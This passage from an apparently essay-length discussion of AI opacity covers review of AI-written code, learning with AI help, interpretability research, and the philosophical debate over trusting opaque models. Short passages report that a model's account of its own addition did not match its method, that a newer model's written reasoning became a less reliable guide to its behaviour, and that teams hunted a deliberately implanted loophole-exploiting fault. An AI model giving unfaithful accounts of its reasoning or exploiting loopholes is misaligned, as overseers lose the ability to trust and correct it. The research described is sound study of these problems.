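| Pull requests labelled as written by AI | almost none | about 90% |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

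The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. If the "before" percentages also held in early 2025, the number of changes that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, so people at this company did more careful reviewing than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

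The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Most of the added reviews were approvals without comment, but a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong may also write nothing. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and later maintenance problems. The measures also cannot show whether anyone understands the code. According to Naur, a program that nobody understands can keep producing useful results until someone needs to change it.

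Other data suggest that reviewers elsewhere are stretched too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, and reports that human comments per thousand lines have fallen by roughly half since early 2024. Longer changes would lower this figure even if reviewers wrote as much as before, but each line would still get less attention. AI-written changes were also about 8 percentage points less likely than other changes to get a human review. That gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors more equally, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people.

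*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes further research with mixed results. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review, and that people who do take part often steer the AI rather than check its code independently. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviews of AI-written code take 11.8% more rounds than human reviews of human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, both took about the same number of rounds.

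AI can review the code as well, but a survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that this removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume. The paper's interviews suggest that people turn to AI review because they already have too much to read. AI review can catch mistakes, but it does not give a colleague the knowledge of the code that a human review passes on, so the chain Wardley describes still lacks the person who understands.

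### Learning to read code with AI help

Recovering an understanding of AI-written code takes people who are able to read it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers still gain this ability when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. The two carried out the research at Anthropic, which would hardly have wanted to find that its kind of product harms learning. InfoQ (2026) and the website AI Productivity describe the procedure:

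1. The researchers recruited 52 software engineers who had used the Python programming language at least weekly for a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once.
2. One group could consult an AI assistant, the language model GPT-4o, in a chat window. The other had only web search and written documentation.
3. Both groups had 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio.
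4. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, which tested skills such as finding errors and reading code.

The average score was 50% in the group with AI and 67% in the group without it, according to Anthropic. That is a difference of 17 percentage points, which news reports often call "17% lower", and it means the AI group earned about a quarter fewer marks. The effect size was d = 0.738. If scores are normally distributed, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill that someone checking AI-written code most needs. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

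Engineers without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, and The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that working through these errors apparently helped them learn. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked conceptual questions may already have been more curious or able programmers.

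The experiment was small and participants programmed for less than an hour, so it cannot show what happens to programmers who work with AI for years. The AI was also a chat assistant, not one of the later systems that write whole programs on their own. Other research is mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI scored higher on a test they took without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews these experiments and others, including a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate work but left them less able to work without it afterwards. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. So AI does not have to damage learning, but handing over the whole task, as people do in vibe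 coding, probably does.

### Whether unread code is as opaque as a learned model

AI-written code is not opaque in the same way as the system that wrote it. Colleagues can read a human programmer's code even though nobody can explain in detail how the programmer's brain produced it, and the same applies to code written by an AI. Each instruction has a fixed meaning, and an engineer can find out which other parts of the program use it, change it and watch what happens. In Burrell's classification, unread code is closest to the opacity that comes from lack of training, with lack of time added, rather than the opacity that comes from the mismatch between human reasoning and a learned model's calculations. A person with enough skill and patience could read all the code and say what each part does, but could not do the same with a language model's weights.

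The strength of this distinction depends on whether anyone will ever read the code. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used AI to port it, which means adapting existing software to a new setting. The port took 11 days and came to 535,496 lines, or about 48,700 a day, with one engineer supervising. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful reading, one person would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read it once, and the AI could change it many times in that period.

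A port is also a favourable case, because people can compare the new program with the old one, whose design they already know. A program that AI writes from scratch may never have had a theory, in Naur's sense, in any person's mind. There is then no veteran to consult, and there may be parts that no one ever had a reason for. Companies can save people's instructions to the AI, which record some of the purposes, but Naur's group B had far fuller documents and still missed the point of the design.

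One defence of unread code is that nobody needs to understand all of it. The engineers who investigated the blackout recovered only as much understanding as they needed to explain one fault, and AI tools may make that kind of search faster. People can also throw a bad program away and have AI write another, so Naur's own remedy takes much less work than it did in 1985. But Naur recommended a fresh start because the new team would build up a theory as it worked. If AI does the rewriting and nobody reads the result, people will understand the second program no better than the first.

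Software becomes harder to understand again as the amount of unread code grows, and also if fewer programmers learn to find errors for themselves. If Zednik is right that practical limits can make a system essentially opaque, a company could accumulate so much unread code that its own software became essentially opaque. The company could reverse this by hiring enough good programmers and giving them time to read the code, but that would not be enough to make a learned model's weights intelligible.

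## What is known and not known about a learned model

The developers of a language model can read all the code they wrote, and a good programmer could explain most of it. Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that this code can't be mysterious, because somebody had to specify what the network consists of and how to train it. But nobody wrote the procedure that the trained network follows when it answers a question.

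### How training produces a mechanism that nobody wrote

A program can learn from data and still be easy to understand. Suppose a programmer has a record of the temperatures at which a householder turned the heating on or off. The programmer decides that a program will multiply the temperature by one number, add another number, and turn on the heating if the result is positive. A computer then finds the two numbers:

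1. It starts with random values and applies the rule to every case in the record.
2. It measures how far the results differ from what the householder did.
3. For each number, it calculates whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and changes the number slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
4. It repeats this until the error stops falling.

This procedure is called gradient descent. Suppose it ends with the rule −2.1T + 37.8, where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 16 degrees the result is 4.2, so the heating comes on, and at 20 degrees it is −4.2, so the heating stays off. The heating switches at 37.8/2.1 = 18 degrees. Nobody typed 18 into the program, but anyone who can solve the equation can find it, so learning alone does not make a program opaque.

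Programs become harder to read as they grow. *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* (Lo, 2022) describes networks of about a hundred units that recognise handwritten digits. A data scientist who looks at the weights can make only educated guesses, such as that one unit responds to a straight line and another to a slant. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

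Even a readable weight can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Lo gives the example of a model that predicts the prices of flats from features such as size, location and number of rooms. Engineers often add a step that shrinks the weights, so that the model predicts prices more accurately for flats it has not seen. Location may have a larger weight than the number of rooms before this step and a smaller one after it. The weights still show how the model calculates a price, but they are poor evidence of what buyers care about.

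Gradient descent also trains language models. A network consists of layers of simple units, usually called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. In the main stage of training, the goal is to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. This goal defines a good output but not how to produce one. Training keeps any change to the weights that reduces the error, whether or not a person could make sense of it, much as breeders kept the animals with the best fleeces.

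### What the developers can look up

| What there is to know | Whether the developers know it |
|---|---|
| Architecture (the network's layers and how they connect) | Yes, because they chose it |
| Training procedure and goal | Yes, because they wrote or chose the code |
| Training data | They have it, but nobody could read it all |
| Weights | Yes, they can print every one |
| Arithmetic that led to a particular output | Yes, a computer can record every step |
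| Procedure that the weights carry out | Only for some small networks and a few behaviours of large ones |
| Why this output appeared and not another | Seldom, and then only in part |

Someone can know all the arithmetic a learned model performs without knowing what procedure it follows. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) explains this by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm, or general procedure, the program follows. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular run, including the data and hardware used.

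Suppose a program sorts names by repeatedly picking the one that comes first in the alphabet. Someone who knows that it works this way has functional transparency. A programmer who can say which lines of code compare the names and which move them has structural transparency. An engineer who finds that Tuesday's list came out wrong because it contained a blank entry has gained some run transparency.

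People can have one kind of transparency without the others. Creel's example of missing run transparency is a telescope on a high-altitude balloon, where cosmic rays can change stored data. An engineer could not discover this by studying the code. Climate models often lack functional transparency because programmers have added so many local fixes that the original procedure no longer describes the program. The problem Creel describes resembles what Weizenbaum and Naur found in old software, though in a climate model a person at least wrote each fix.

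A learned model involves two algorithms, one that trains it and one that it follows after training. Developers have functional transparency for the training algorithm but mostly lack it for the learned one. They can trace how a small network responds to a picture, neuron by neuron, without knowing why it classified the picture correctly or how much each neuron contributed. A diagram of the parts helps explain ordinary software, but it explains little about a learned model because the parts are so small, simple and numerous.

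Humphreys once suggested that a calculation would become transparent if someone could slow it down and examine each step. Creel disagrees, because a long program could take more than a lifetime to check and the checker might still not understand how the steps work together. GPT-3 performs about 350 billion operations to produce each word or part of a word, typically one multiplication and one addition per weight. A person who did one every second would need about 11,000 years. Even if they got every result right, they would have no better idea of why the model produced "clover" and not "honey".

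### Three features in two numbers

In early work on image recognition, researchers found some neurons that each stood for one thing. Amodei describes one that detected cars, based partly on whether other neurons had detected wheels underneath. But in language models, he and his colleagues found that most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and the number of dimensions is how many numbers a layer uses to represent the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks do this when each feature is rare. They also found that the best arrangement of three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle.

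The three features then point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane:

- feature A is the direction (1, 0);
- feature B is the direction (−0.5, 0.87);
- feature C is the direction (−0.5, −0.87).

If an input contains only feature B at full strength, the layer holds the numbers −0.5 and 0.87. To read how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies each number by the matching component of the feature's direction and adds the results. Reading B correctly gives 1, but reading A gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, although A is absent. This false reading is called interference.

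A neuron that replaces negative totals with zero removes this interference, so A correctly reads as absent. But if A and B are both present, the layer holds 0.5 and 0.87, and each of them reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and the layer holds only zeros. These errors matter little when features are rare. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more of the three appear together in only about 3 inputs in 10,000. In return, the network can represent three features with two numbers.

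The first number is −0.5 for both B and C, so it is not enough to tell them apart. It has no meaning on its own, and researchers find roughly the same when they look at single neurons in a language model. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so interference between any two features can be slight.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a neuron can respond to several features even when no directions overlap. If two features have perpendicular directions that lie at an angle to the neurons, each neuron responds partly to both. So neurons that respond to several features do not by themselves prove that a network uses superposition.

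Shi and colleagues also show that whether researchers can recover the features depends on the method they use. A method that only multiplies and adds, and must work for every combination of features, needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of the number of features present at once. More elaborate methods, which search for the smallest set of features that fits the numbers, need far fewer dimensions. This gives researchers some hope of recovering the features of a real network, but they usually don't know in advance what those features are.

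### A small network that researchers worked out

Researchers have fully explained how some small networks work. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one to add numbers modulo 113, which means that 0 comes after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had one layer, with 512 neurons and well over 200,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and soon got all of those right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

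Nobody had given the network a method. When the researchers studied its weights, they found that it used trigonometry:

1. It turns each number a into an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the angles x and y for the two numbers by the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar formula for the sine. This gives the angle for their sum.
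3. For each possible answer, it calculates the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle for the sum. The cosine is 1 for the correct answer, because full turns make no difference, and smaller for all the others.
4. It does this for several values of k, adds up the cosines and gives the answer with the highest total.

A single value of k would leave too little margin for error. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, barely less than the correct answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from several values of k. The wrong answers that score nearly as high as the correct one differ from one value to another, so only the correct answer scores high for all of them. This network mainly used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

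Nanda and colleagues had four kinds of evidence for this account. They found regular waves throughout the network's weights and activity, and the final weights matched the cosines and sines that the method needs. Most single neurons also closely fitted simple formulas built from sines and cosines. Finally, the network did no better than chance when the researchers removed the five main frequencies, but its performance improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. The removal test is the most convincing, because a pattern in the weights could have been a by-product that the network did not use.

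The explanation also showed that the trigonometric method had developed gradually while the network was still failing on new sums. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed what the network had memorised. Someone who saw only the test scores would have thought that the network had learned nothing useful for thousands of rounds.

Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime number seemed harder to understand. Earlier researchers found that these networks used all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these researchers used the wrong mathematical tool. They had looked for waves suited to addition, and a version of the tool suited to multiplication showed a simple pattern. The network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

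For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7, since 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5 and 3⁶ = 1. To multiply 5 by 6, one adds their exponents, 5 and 3, to get 8. The powers repeat after six steps, so 3⁸ = 3² = 2. This matches the ordinary product, 30, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

An explanation of one network may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers who changed the training settings got qualitatively different mechanisms for the same addition task, but argues that these mechanisms share an abstract algorithm. If the paper is right, functional transparency may carry over from one network to the next, but researchers would still have to work out how each new network's weights implement the algorithm.

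### Looking inside large language models

Nanda and colleagues could check their account against every possible sum. Nobody can list every possible question for a language model, so researchers who study one first try to identify its features. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes the numbers in one layer of the model and is trained to rebuild them from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. In the triangle example, a working autoencoder would take in −0.5 and 0.87 and output feature B at full strength. Researchers then label each direction by looking at which texts activate it.

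According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One represented "genres of music that express discontent" and another represented hedging or hesitation. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, the 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

Anthropic's researchers also changed the strength of some features. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Gyges takes this as good evidence that the label describes what the feature does. The experiment shows that the feature can affect the model's output, but not how much it contributes to answers when nobody has amplified it.

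Researchers then began tracing circuits, which are groups of features that affect one another. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". So the model identifies the state as an intermediate step and does not simply retrieve a stored link between Dallas and Austin. Anthropic's researchers also found that a model sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, and that it uses some of the same concepts in different languages.

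Anthropic's researchers traced circuits by replacing parts of the model with a more readable substitute that imitates those parts' calculations, then following how the substitute's features affected one another. In 2025 they reported that this gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even in those cases, they thought they had found only a small part of the mechanism. The researchers had chosen the prompts, which were mostly short, so the share would probably be lower in everyday use.

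Amodei also reports a more practical test, in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The test was easier than real diagnosis in one respect, because the teams knew there was a fault to find.

The survey by Shi and colleagues gives reasons to be careful about the features themselves. Researchers often judge a feature by whether a verbal description of it predicts when it will be active, but a feature can pass this test even if the model does not use it. Sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points also scored nearly as well on several common tests as fully trained ones. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that the method has found the features the network uses.

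Sparse autoencoders can also split one of the network's features into several, which makes any count of features hard to interpret, including Anthropic's 30 million. Shi and colleagues propose grading claims on a scale from showing that a property is present in the network's activity to explaining the network's computation. To support a claim near the top, researchers have to change a feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour, as Anthropic did with the bridge feature.

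The methods are still useful, just as a blood test that tracks a disease can help a doctor who lacks a full theory of the disease. Shi and colleagues report that recovered features have helped people detect particular concepts and change what a model does in particular settings. These results show that the features carry information, but they fall well short of a mechanistic understanding of a whole model.

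### A model's account of its own addition

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its circuits. When Gyges asked Claude for a poem about bees and an explanation of its choices, Claude's explanation for mentioning clover seemed at least partly true. But Gyges could not tell what had caused either the poem or the explanation.

Anthropic's researchers compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers with the model's own explanation of how it does so. They gave it the sum 36 + 59 and traced how it reached 95. One group of features estimated that the answer was about 92. Another found that the last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers also asked the model how it had found the answer. Its reply described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

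The model was trained on many explanations of addition written by people, and it probably produced the usual one. Its ability to add came from a separate part of what it learned, which included no explanation. This does not make its answer a lie, since lying would require knowledge of the actual method. A person who explains a zipper badly makes a similar mistake, but can take the zipper apart and correct the explanation.

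This finding concerns one model and one kind of task, so it can't show how often such explanations are wrong. But it shows that a clear, plausible explanation can describe a correct way of adding that isn't the one the model used. Developers also read the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

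### Why distributed understanding does not extend to the weights

Distributed understanding requires known parts, reliable interfaces and experts whom others can find. A company that runs a chatbot can meet these conditions for nearly everything around the model, including the web servers, the chips and the training code, but not yet for the inside of the model.

No one is an expert on most of a learned model's features and circuits, whereas each part of the telephone network was somebody's job. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, but when he wrote, researchers had found only a small number of them by hand.

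The network's layers have a sort of interface. Each one passes on a list of numbers, and the developers know how long the list is, but nobody has stated what the numbers mean. Unlike Parnas's storage module, a layer has no specification of what it should return, so an engineer who changes the layer can't check it against one. Superposition makes this worse, because a change to one feature can alter the readings of others.

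A learned model may still divide into parts more cleanly than it appears to. In some of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, features fell into separate groups that did not interfere with each other. Features that tended to occur together often got nearly perpendicular directions, so they could be active at the same time with little interference. If large models are organized similarly, researchers could study some groups almost independently, like the rooms in Simon's building. But the toy networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, so this is only a possibility.

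When a learned model fails, nobody remembers why the faulty circuit is there, because nobody designed it. A researcher can become an expert on parts of one model after months of study, but the company may replace that model within months, and experiments on networks trained to do addition suggest that circuits can change with the training settings.

### Whether ordinary software keeps users more in the dark

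Lo draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same ignorance. He is concerned with the difference between what producers know and what everyone else knows, because a company that understands its system can hide a bias from people who don't. Lo argues that this difference is large in ordinary software, because the programmers understand the program's logic well but few outsiders could read enough of the code to criticise it. With a complex learned model, not even the data scientists who trained it know what the weights mean, so outsiders with equal access would be at no great disadvantage.

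Lo then argues that learned models could be easier to inspect than ordinary software. The code that trains a model is fairly short and relies on widely available libraries, and most of what makes the model distinctive comes from its data. An outside auditor could therefore examine how a company collected and cleaned the data, how it designed the model and what the model predicts, without reading a huge program. Lo also thinks companies would find it harder to refuse an audit by claiming that their code is a trade secret. He concludes that governments should require these audits and that researchers should worry less about translating a model's workings into human reasons.

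Lo's argument about power is a good one, and it identifies something the comparison with streetcars leaves out, which is that a streetcar company knows more than its passengers and could mislead them about the brakes. But if the company were as ignorant as its passengers, they still would not know whether the brakes work. The argument shows at most that a company cannot conceal a mechanism it does not understand.

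The equality also depends on access that outsiders seldom have. Lo accepts that companies know more about the data and design, and says his conclusion holds only if governments enforce audits. Without the weights, an outsider could not do the kind of research Anthropic did on its own models. As researchers learn to explain more circuits, companies will gain knowledge that their customers lack, and the gap that Lo expected to shrink could grow again.

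Lo's point about trade secrets also seems weak for today's large models. Gyges says that new techniques for making networks work better are worth a phenomenal amount of money, which gives companies a strong reason to keep their training methods secret. Lo's description fits a bank that trains a modest model with standard software better than a company that develops its own language models.

Lo also compares Creel's categories with Burrell's, and pairs secrecy with a lack of transparency about algorithms. But Creel sets secrecy aside and considers only the opacity that skilled people face even with full access. An audit can remove secrecy without reducing that opacity. Lo would accept this, since he wants audits to examine the data and the predictions, not the weights.

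### Whether anyone could ever understand it

Humphreys suspected that some learned representations might be essentially opaque to people, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* explains why. He thought scientists could keep control of a computer method as long as they could translate what it did into their own terms. In psychiatry, for example, specialists have traditionally helped choose which features of a brain scan a program should use, such as the thickness of the cortex. A network can now construct its own features from the scan, and psychiatrists may have no words for them.

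The multiplication networks looked less intelligible than the addition networks for a while because of the tool people were using to examine them. Other mechanisms may resist explanation today because nobody has found the right way to describe them. Failure to explain a model is therefore weak evidence that it cannot be explained.

But arithmetic is a favourable case. Mathematicians already knew about clocks and logarithms, so researchers could recognise these methods. Lo remarks that if people could translate a model into their own reasoning, they could in theory have programmed it by hand. Addition and multiplication fit this remark, since any beginner can program them. Companies train language models largely because nobody knows how to program their abilities directly, and researchers have so far explained only fragments of those abilities.

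Gyges thinks some systems may be impossible to understand. If training removed everything superfluous from a model, the shortest explanation of its behaviour would be the whole model, and no one could hold billions of numbers in mind at once. The one network that Nanda and colleagues analysed worked slightly better after they removed 95% of its frequencies, so it was far from this limit. Large models may have fewer superfluous parts, but nobody has shown that they have none.

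Even a model with no shorter complete explanation could have useful partial ones. Humphreys' definition of opacity concerns only the relevant elements, and people deciding whether to rely on a model for medical advice may not need to know how it writes poetry. They do need to know what leads it to recommend one drug over another, including whether it sometimes does so for bad reasons. Researchers might learn this without understanding the rest of the model. For particular behaviours like these, the evidence so far fits present ignorance better than essential opacity. Whether a large model as a whole is essentially opaque remains an open question.

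If "impossible" is read practically, as Zednik reads it, whether a model is impossible to understand depends partly on how much work people can do. Suppose a model has a million circuits and each takes a researcher one week to explain. A thousand researchers would need about 19 years, by which time the model would be long obsolete. Anthropic already uses an AI system to label features and hopes to automate the search for circuits as well. This could make the work feasible, but people would then rely on one model they do not understand to explain another, and would need a way to check its explanations.

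## Trust when no expert understands the system

Scientists constantly use results that they could not check themselves, and philosophers have developed an account of when this is reasonable, based on trust between people. Some philosophers think this account cannot cover learned models. If it did, it would support premise 3 of the continuity argument, that what made past reliance reasonable is still present.

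### Trusting people whose work one cannot check

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics article with 99 authors, which reported how long a type of subatomic particle lasts before it decays. Building the equipment, collecting the data and analysing them had taken well over a hundred person-years. No physicist could have done all this alone, and some of the authors could not have said how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. Yet physicists would say that the result is known. Hardwig thought this meant that either only the group knows the result, or each physicist knows it even though other people have much of the evidence.

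In either case the physicists have to trust one another, because a physicist who cannot repeat a colleague's measurement depends on that colleague to be competent, careful and honest. In a second article, published in 1991, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, quotes this phrase and reports that most philosophers who study how scientists depend on one another now hold some version of his view.

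They mean trust in the stronger sense, directed at someone others can hold responsible. Koskinen distinguishes it from reliance by citing the philosopher Annette Baier, who remarked that trust can be betrayed but reliance can only be disappointed. A biologist is disappointed when a freezer breaks down and ruins her samples, but betrayed when a colleague invents data. She also has to trust her colleague's judgement about which risks are acceptable, such as how many false alarms to tolerate in order to miss fewer cases of a disease.

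There are checks on this trust. Scientists document their work so others can verify it later, and journals send articles to reviewers. But these checks also require trust, since an editor has to rely on the reviewer to have read the article.

Sanford Goldberg extended this account to instruments in 2020. An instrument has no responsibilities, so depending on one is different from depending on a colleague, but its user can trust the people who designed and built it, who do have responsibilities. Koskinen illustrates the accepted view with a bridge. Anyone who crosses it trusts the engineers and builders, not the bridge itself. Similarly, a biologist who knows no optics can use a microscope, and Weber's passenger can ride a streetcar, because the makers know how these things work and can answer for them.

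### Koskinen's argument

Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, finds this account convincing and argues that AI has broken one of its links. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists have to depend on work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds for trusting someone who can take responsibility for the work.
3. If they depend on an instrument, this person must understand how the instrument works.
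4. Many AI systems used in science are essentially opaque, so nobody understands them, including their developers.
5. The systems cannot take responsibility themselves, so scientists cannot trust them in place of a person.
6. The accepted account of trust therefore does not cover science that depends on such systems.

Koskinen's conclusion is about a philosophical theory. She does not tell scientists to stop using AI, and she leaves open whether the practice or the theory should change. She also sees no problem when scientists use an opaque system only to suggest ideas that they then test by other means.

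Step 4 is stronger than the evidence supports, because researchers may yet learn to explain these systems. But the argument also works with the weaker premise that nobody understands a system today. Scientists who use it now would then have nobody to trust in the way that step 3 requires, though only until researchers could explain the system.

Koskinen's example of what can go wrong is a sticker that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. To a person it looks like a small psychedelic jumble of colours. When it appears in a photograph, the classifier labels the image a toaster, almost regardless of the lighting or what else is in the picture. Nobody is entirely sure why the trick works, but the fault does not come from biased training data.

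One attempt to rescue the account treats a scientist and an instrument as a single "extended" agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if the scientist can respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen thinks that users of opaque classifiers often cannot. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might miss a subtler error.

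Andy Clark drops this requirement, because people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that in science they do. Historians, for example, question recollections before accepting them as evidence, because they know how memory fails. A scientist can come to use a familiar instrument without thinking about it, but she can still examine how it works or ask someone who knows, and she can do neither with an opaque model.

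### What it takes to answer for a system

Uwe Peters, a philosopher at Utrecht University, rejects step 3. In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024), he first points out that much AI-based science uses simple models whose workings are clear, and that these often predict as well as complex ones when the data are well organised. This leaves Koskinen fewer cases to worry about, but doesn't help with the rest.

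Peters's main objection is that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either fully understanding how it works inside or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He thinks the second is enough, so developers can take responsibility for opaque models, and scientists can trust the developers.

He supports this with the example of a three-year-old boy whose parents often don't know why he does what he does. The boy's brain is more complex than any AI system, but his parents still have to answer for the damage he causes. So people can be responsible for something they do not fully understand.

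*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) quotes a rejoinder in which Koskinen accepts that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for opaque tools. But she argues that they lack the informed responsibility that would let them vouch for a result. This is a good reply to the example of the child. Parents may have to pay for a window that their son broke, but nobody would accept his count of the birds in the garden just because his parents are answerable for him.

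Peters answers that developers do more than pay for damage. They choose the training data, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and correct what they find. They can measure how much each feature of the input affects a classifier's results, remove a feature, retrain the classifier and measure again. He worries that Koskinen's view would let developers disclaim responsibility for the quality of a model's results by saying that they do not understand the model.

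Peters's other example, the individual researcher, is harder for Koskinen to dismiss because she says that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to them. Peters takes her sentence that no accountable person fully grasps how AI instruments work, replaces "instrument" with "individual researcher", and the sentence is still true. If trust required full understanding, nobody could trust any scientist.

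Koskinen replies that scientists can make public everything others need to judge whether a conclusion is valid, regardless of what went on in the scientists' heads. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and imagined a snake biting its own tail. Other chemists could test the structure against what they knew about benzene, so they did not have to study his dream.

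Peters considers a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to protein deposits in one region and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. These are good reasons to believe her, even though they do not fully explain how she reached the diagnosis. Peters argues that an opaque model can come with similar reasons if a second program highlights the parts of the scan that most affected the model's diagnosis and the developers report how they trained the model and how accurate it is.

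Koskinen doubts that such a program's explanations justify anything, since they may not match what the model did. Peters grants that no single method is foolproof, but describes ways to test the explanations. Researchers can cover the highlighted area of a scan and see whether the model performs worse, compare several explanation methods, or add noise to the scan and see whether the same area is highlighted.

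Each of them is right about a different kind of scientific work. Kekulé's readers could weigh the evidence for his structure without relying on his judgement, and no opaque process was part of the justification. The radiologist's trained judgement is itself part of the evidence, which makes her more like the model than Koskinen allows. But another radiologist can look at the same scan and form an independent opinion. Scientists often use a model because there are far too many images for people to examine, so they can check only a sample of its results this way.

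Peters also argues that Koskinen asks for a certainty that scientists never have. Scientists draw general conclusions from incomplete evidence and can always be wrong. He proposes treating trust as a matter of degree, so people could trust research that uses opaque AI, but perhaps somewhat less than research done by people alone.

This is reasonable, but scientists can often estimate ordinary uncertainty. A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen people can calculate that a result near 50% will usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure. Nobody can calculate the chance that a classifier has an undiscovered weakness like the one the toaster sticker exposed. But scientists also trust their colleagues without being able to calculate the chance that one of them is inventing data.

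Peters wants more than developers' assurances before scientists trust an opaque model. He wants the model to be accurate and reliable, experts to have verified it, scientists to have helped design it, and its explanations to be sufficiently faithful to what it does. He concedes that current explanation methods may need much improvement. So he has shown that AI-based science could fit the accepted account if "taking responsibility" means what he says, but he hasn't shown that much of it already does.

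### AlphaFold's protein structures

AlphaFold, an AI system made by Google DeepMind, is a good test for both philosophers because biologists already rely on it heavily. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Finding that shape in the laboratory, for instance by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein, is slow and expensive. By 2020 the main public archive held about 170,000 structures. AlphaFold was trained on structures like these, and by 2024 it had predicted more than 200 million, including those of nearly all known proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

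In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova writes that most scientists who use AlphaFold's predictions take a protein structure from the database and work with it as if it were correct. In drug research, later laboratory tests examine the candidate drugs, not the predicted shape of the protein. Testing every shape first would remove the reason for using AlphaFold.

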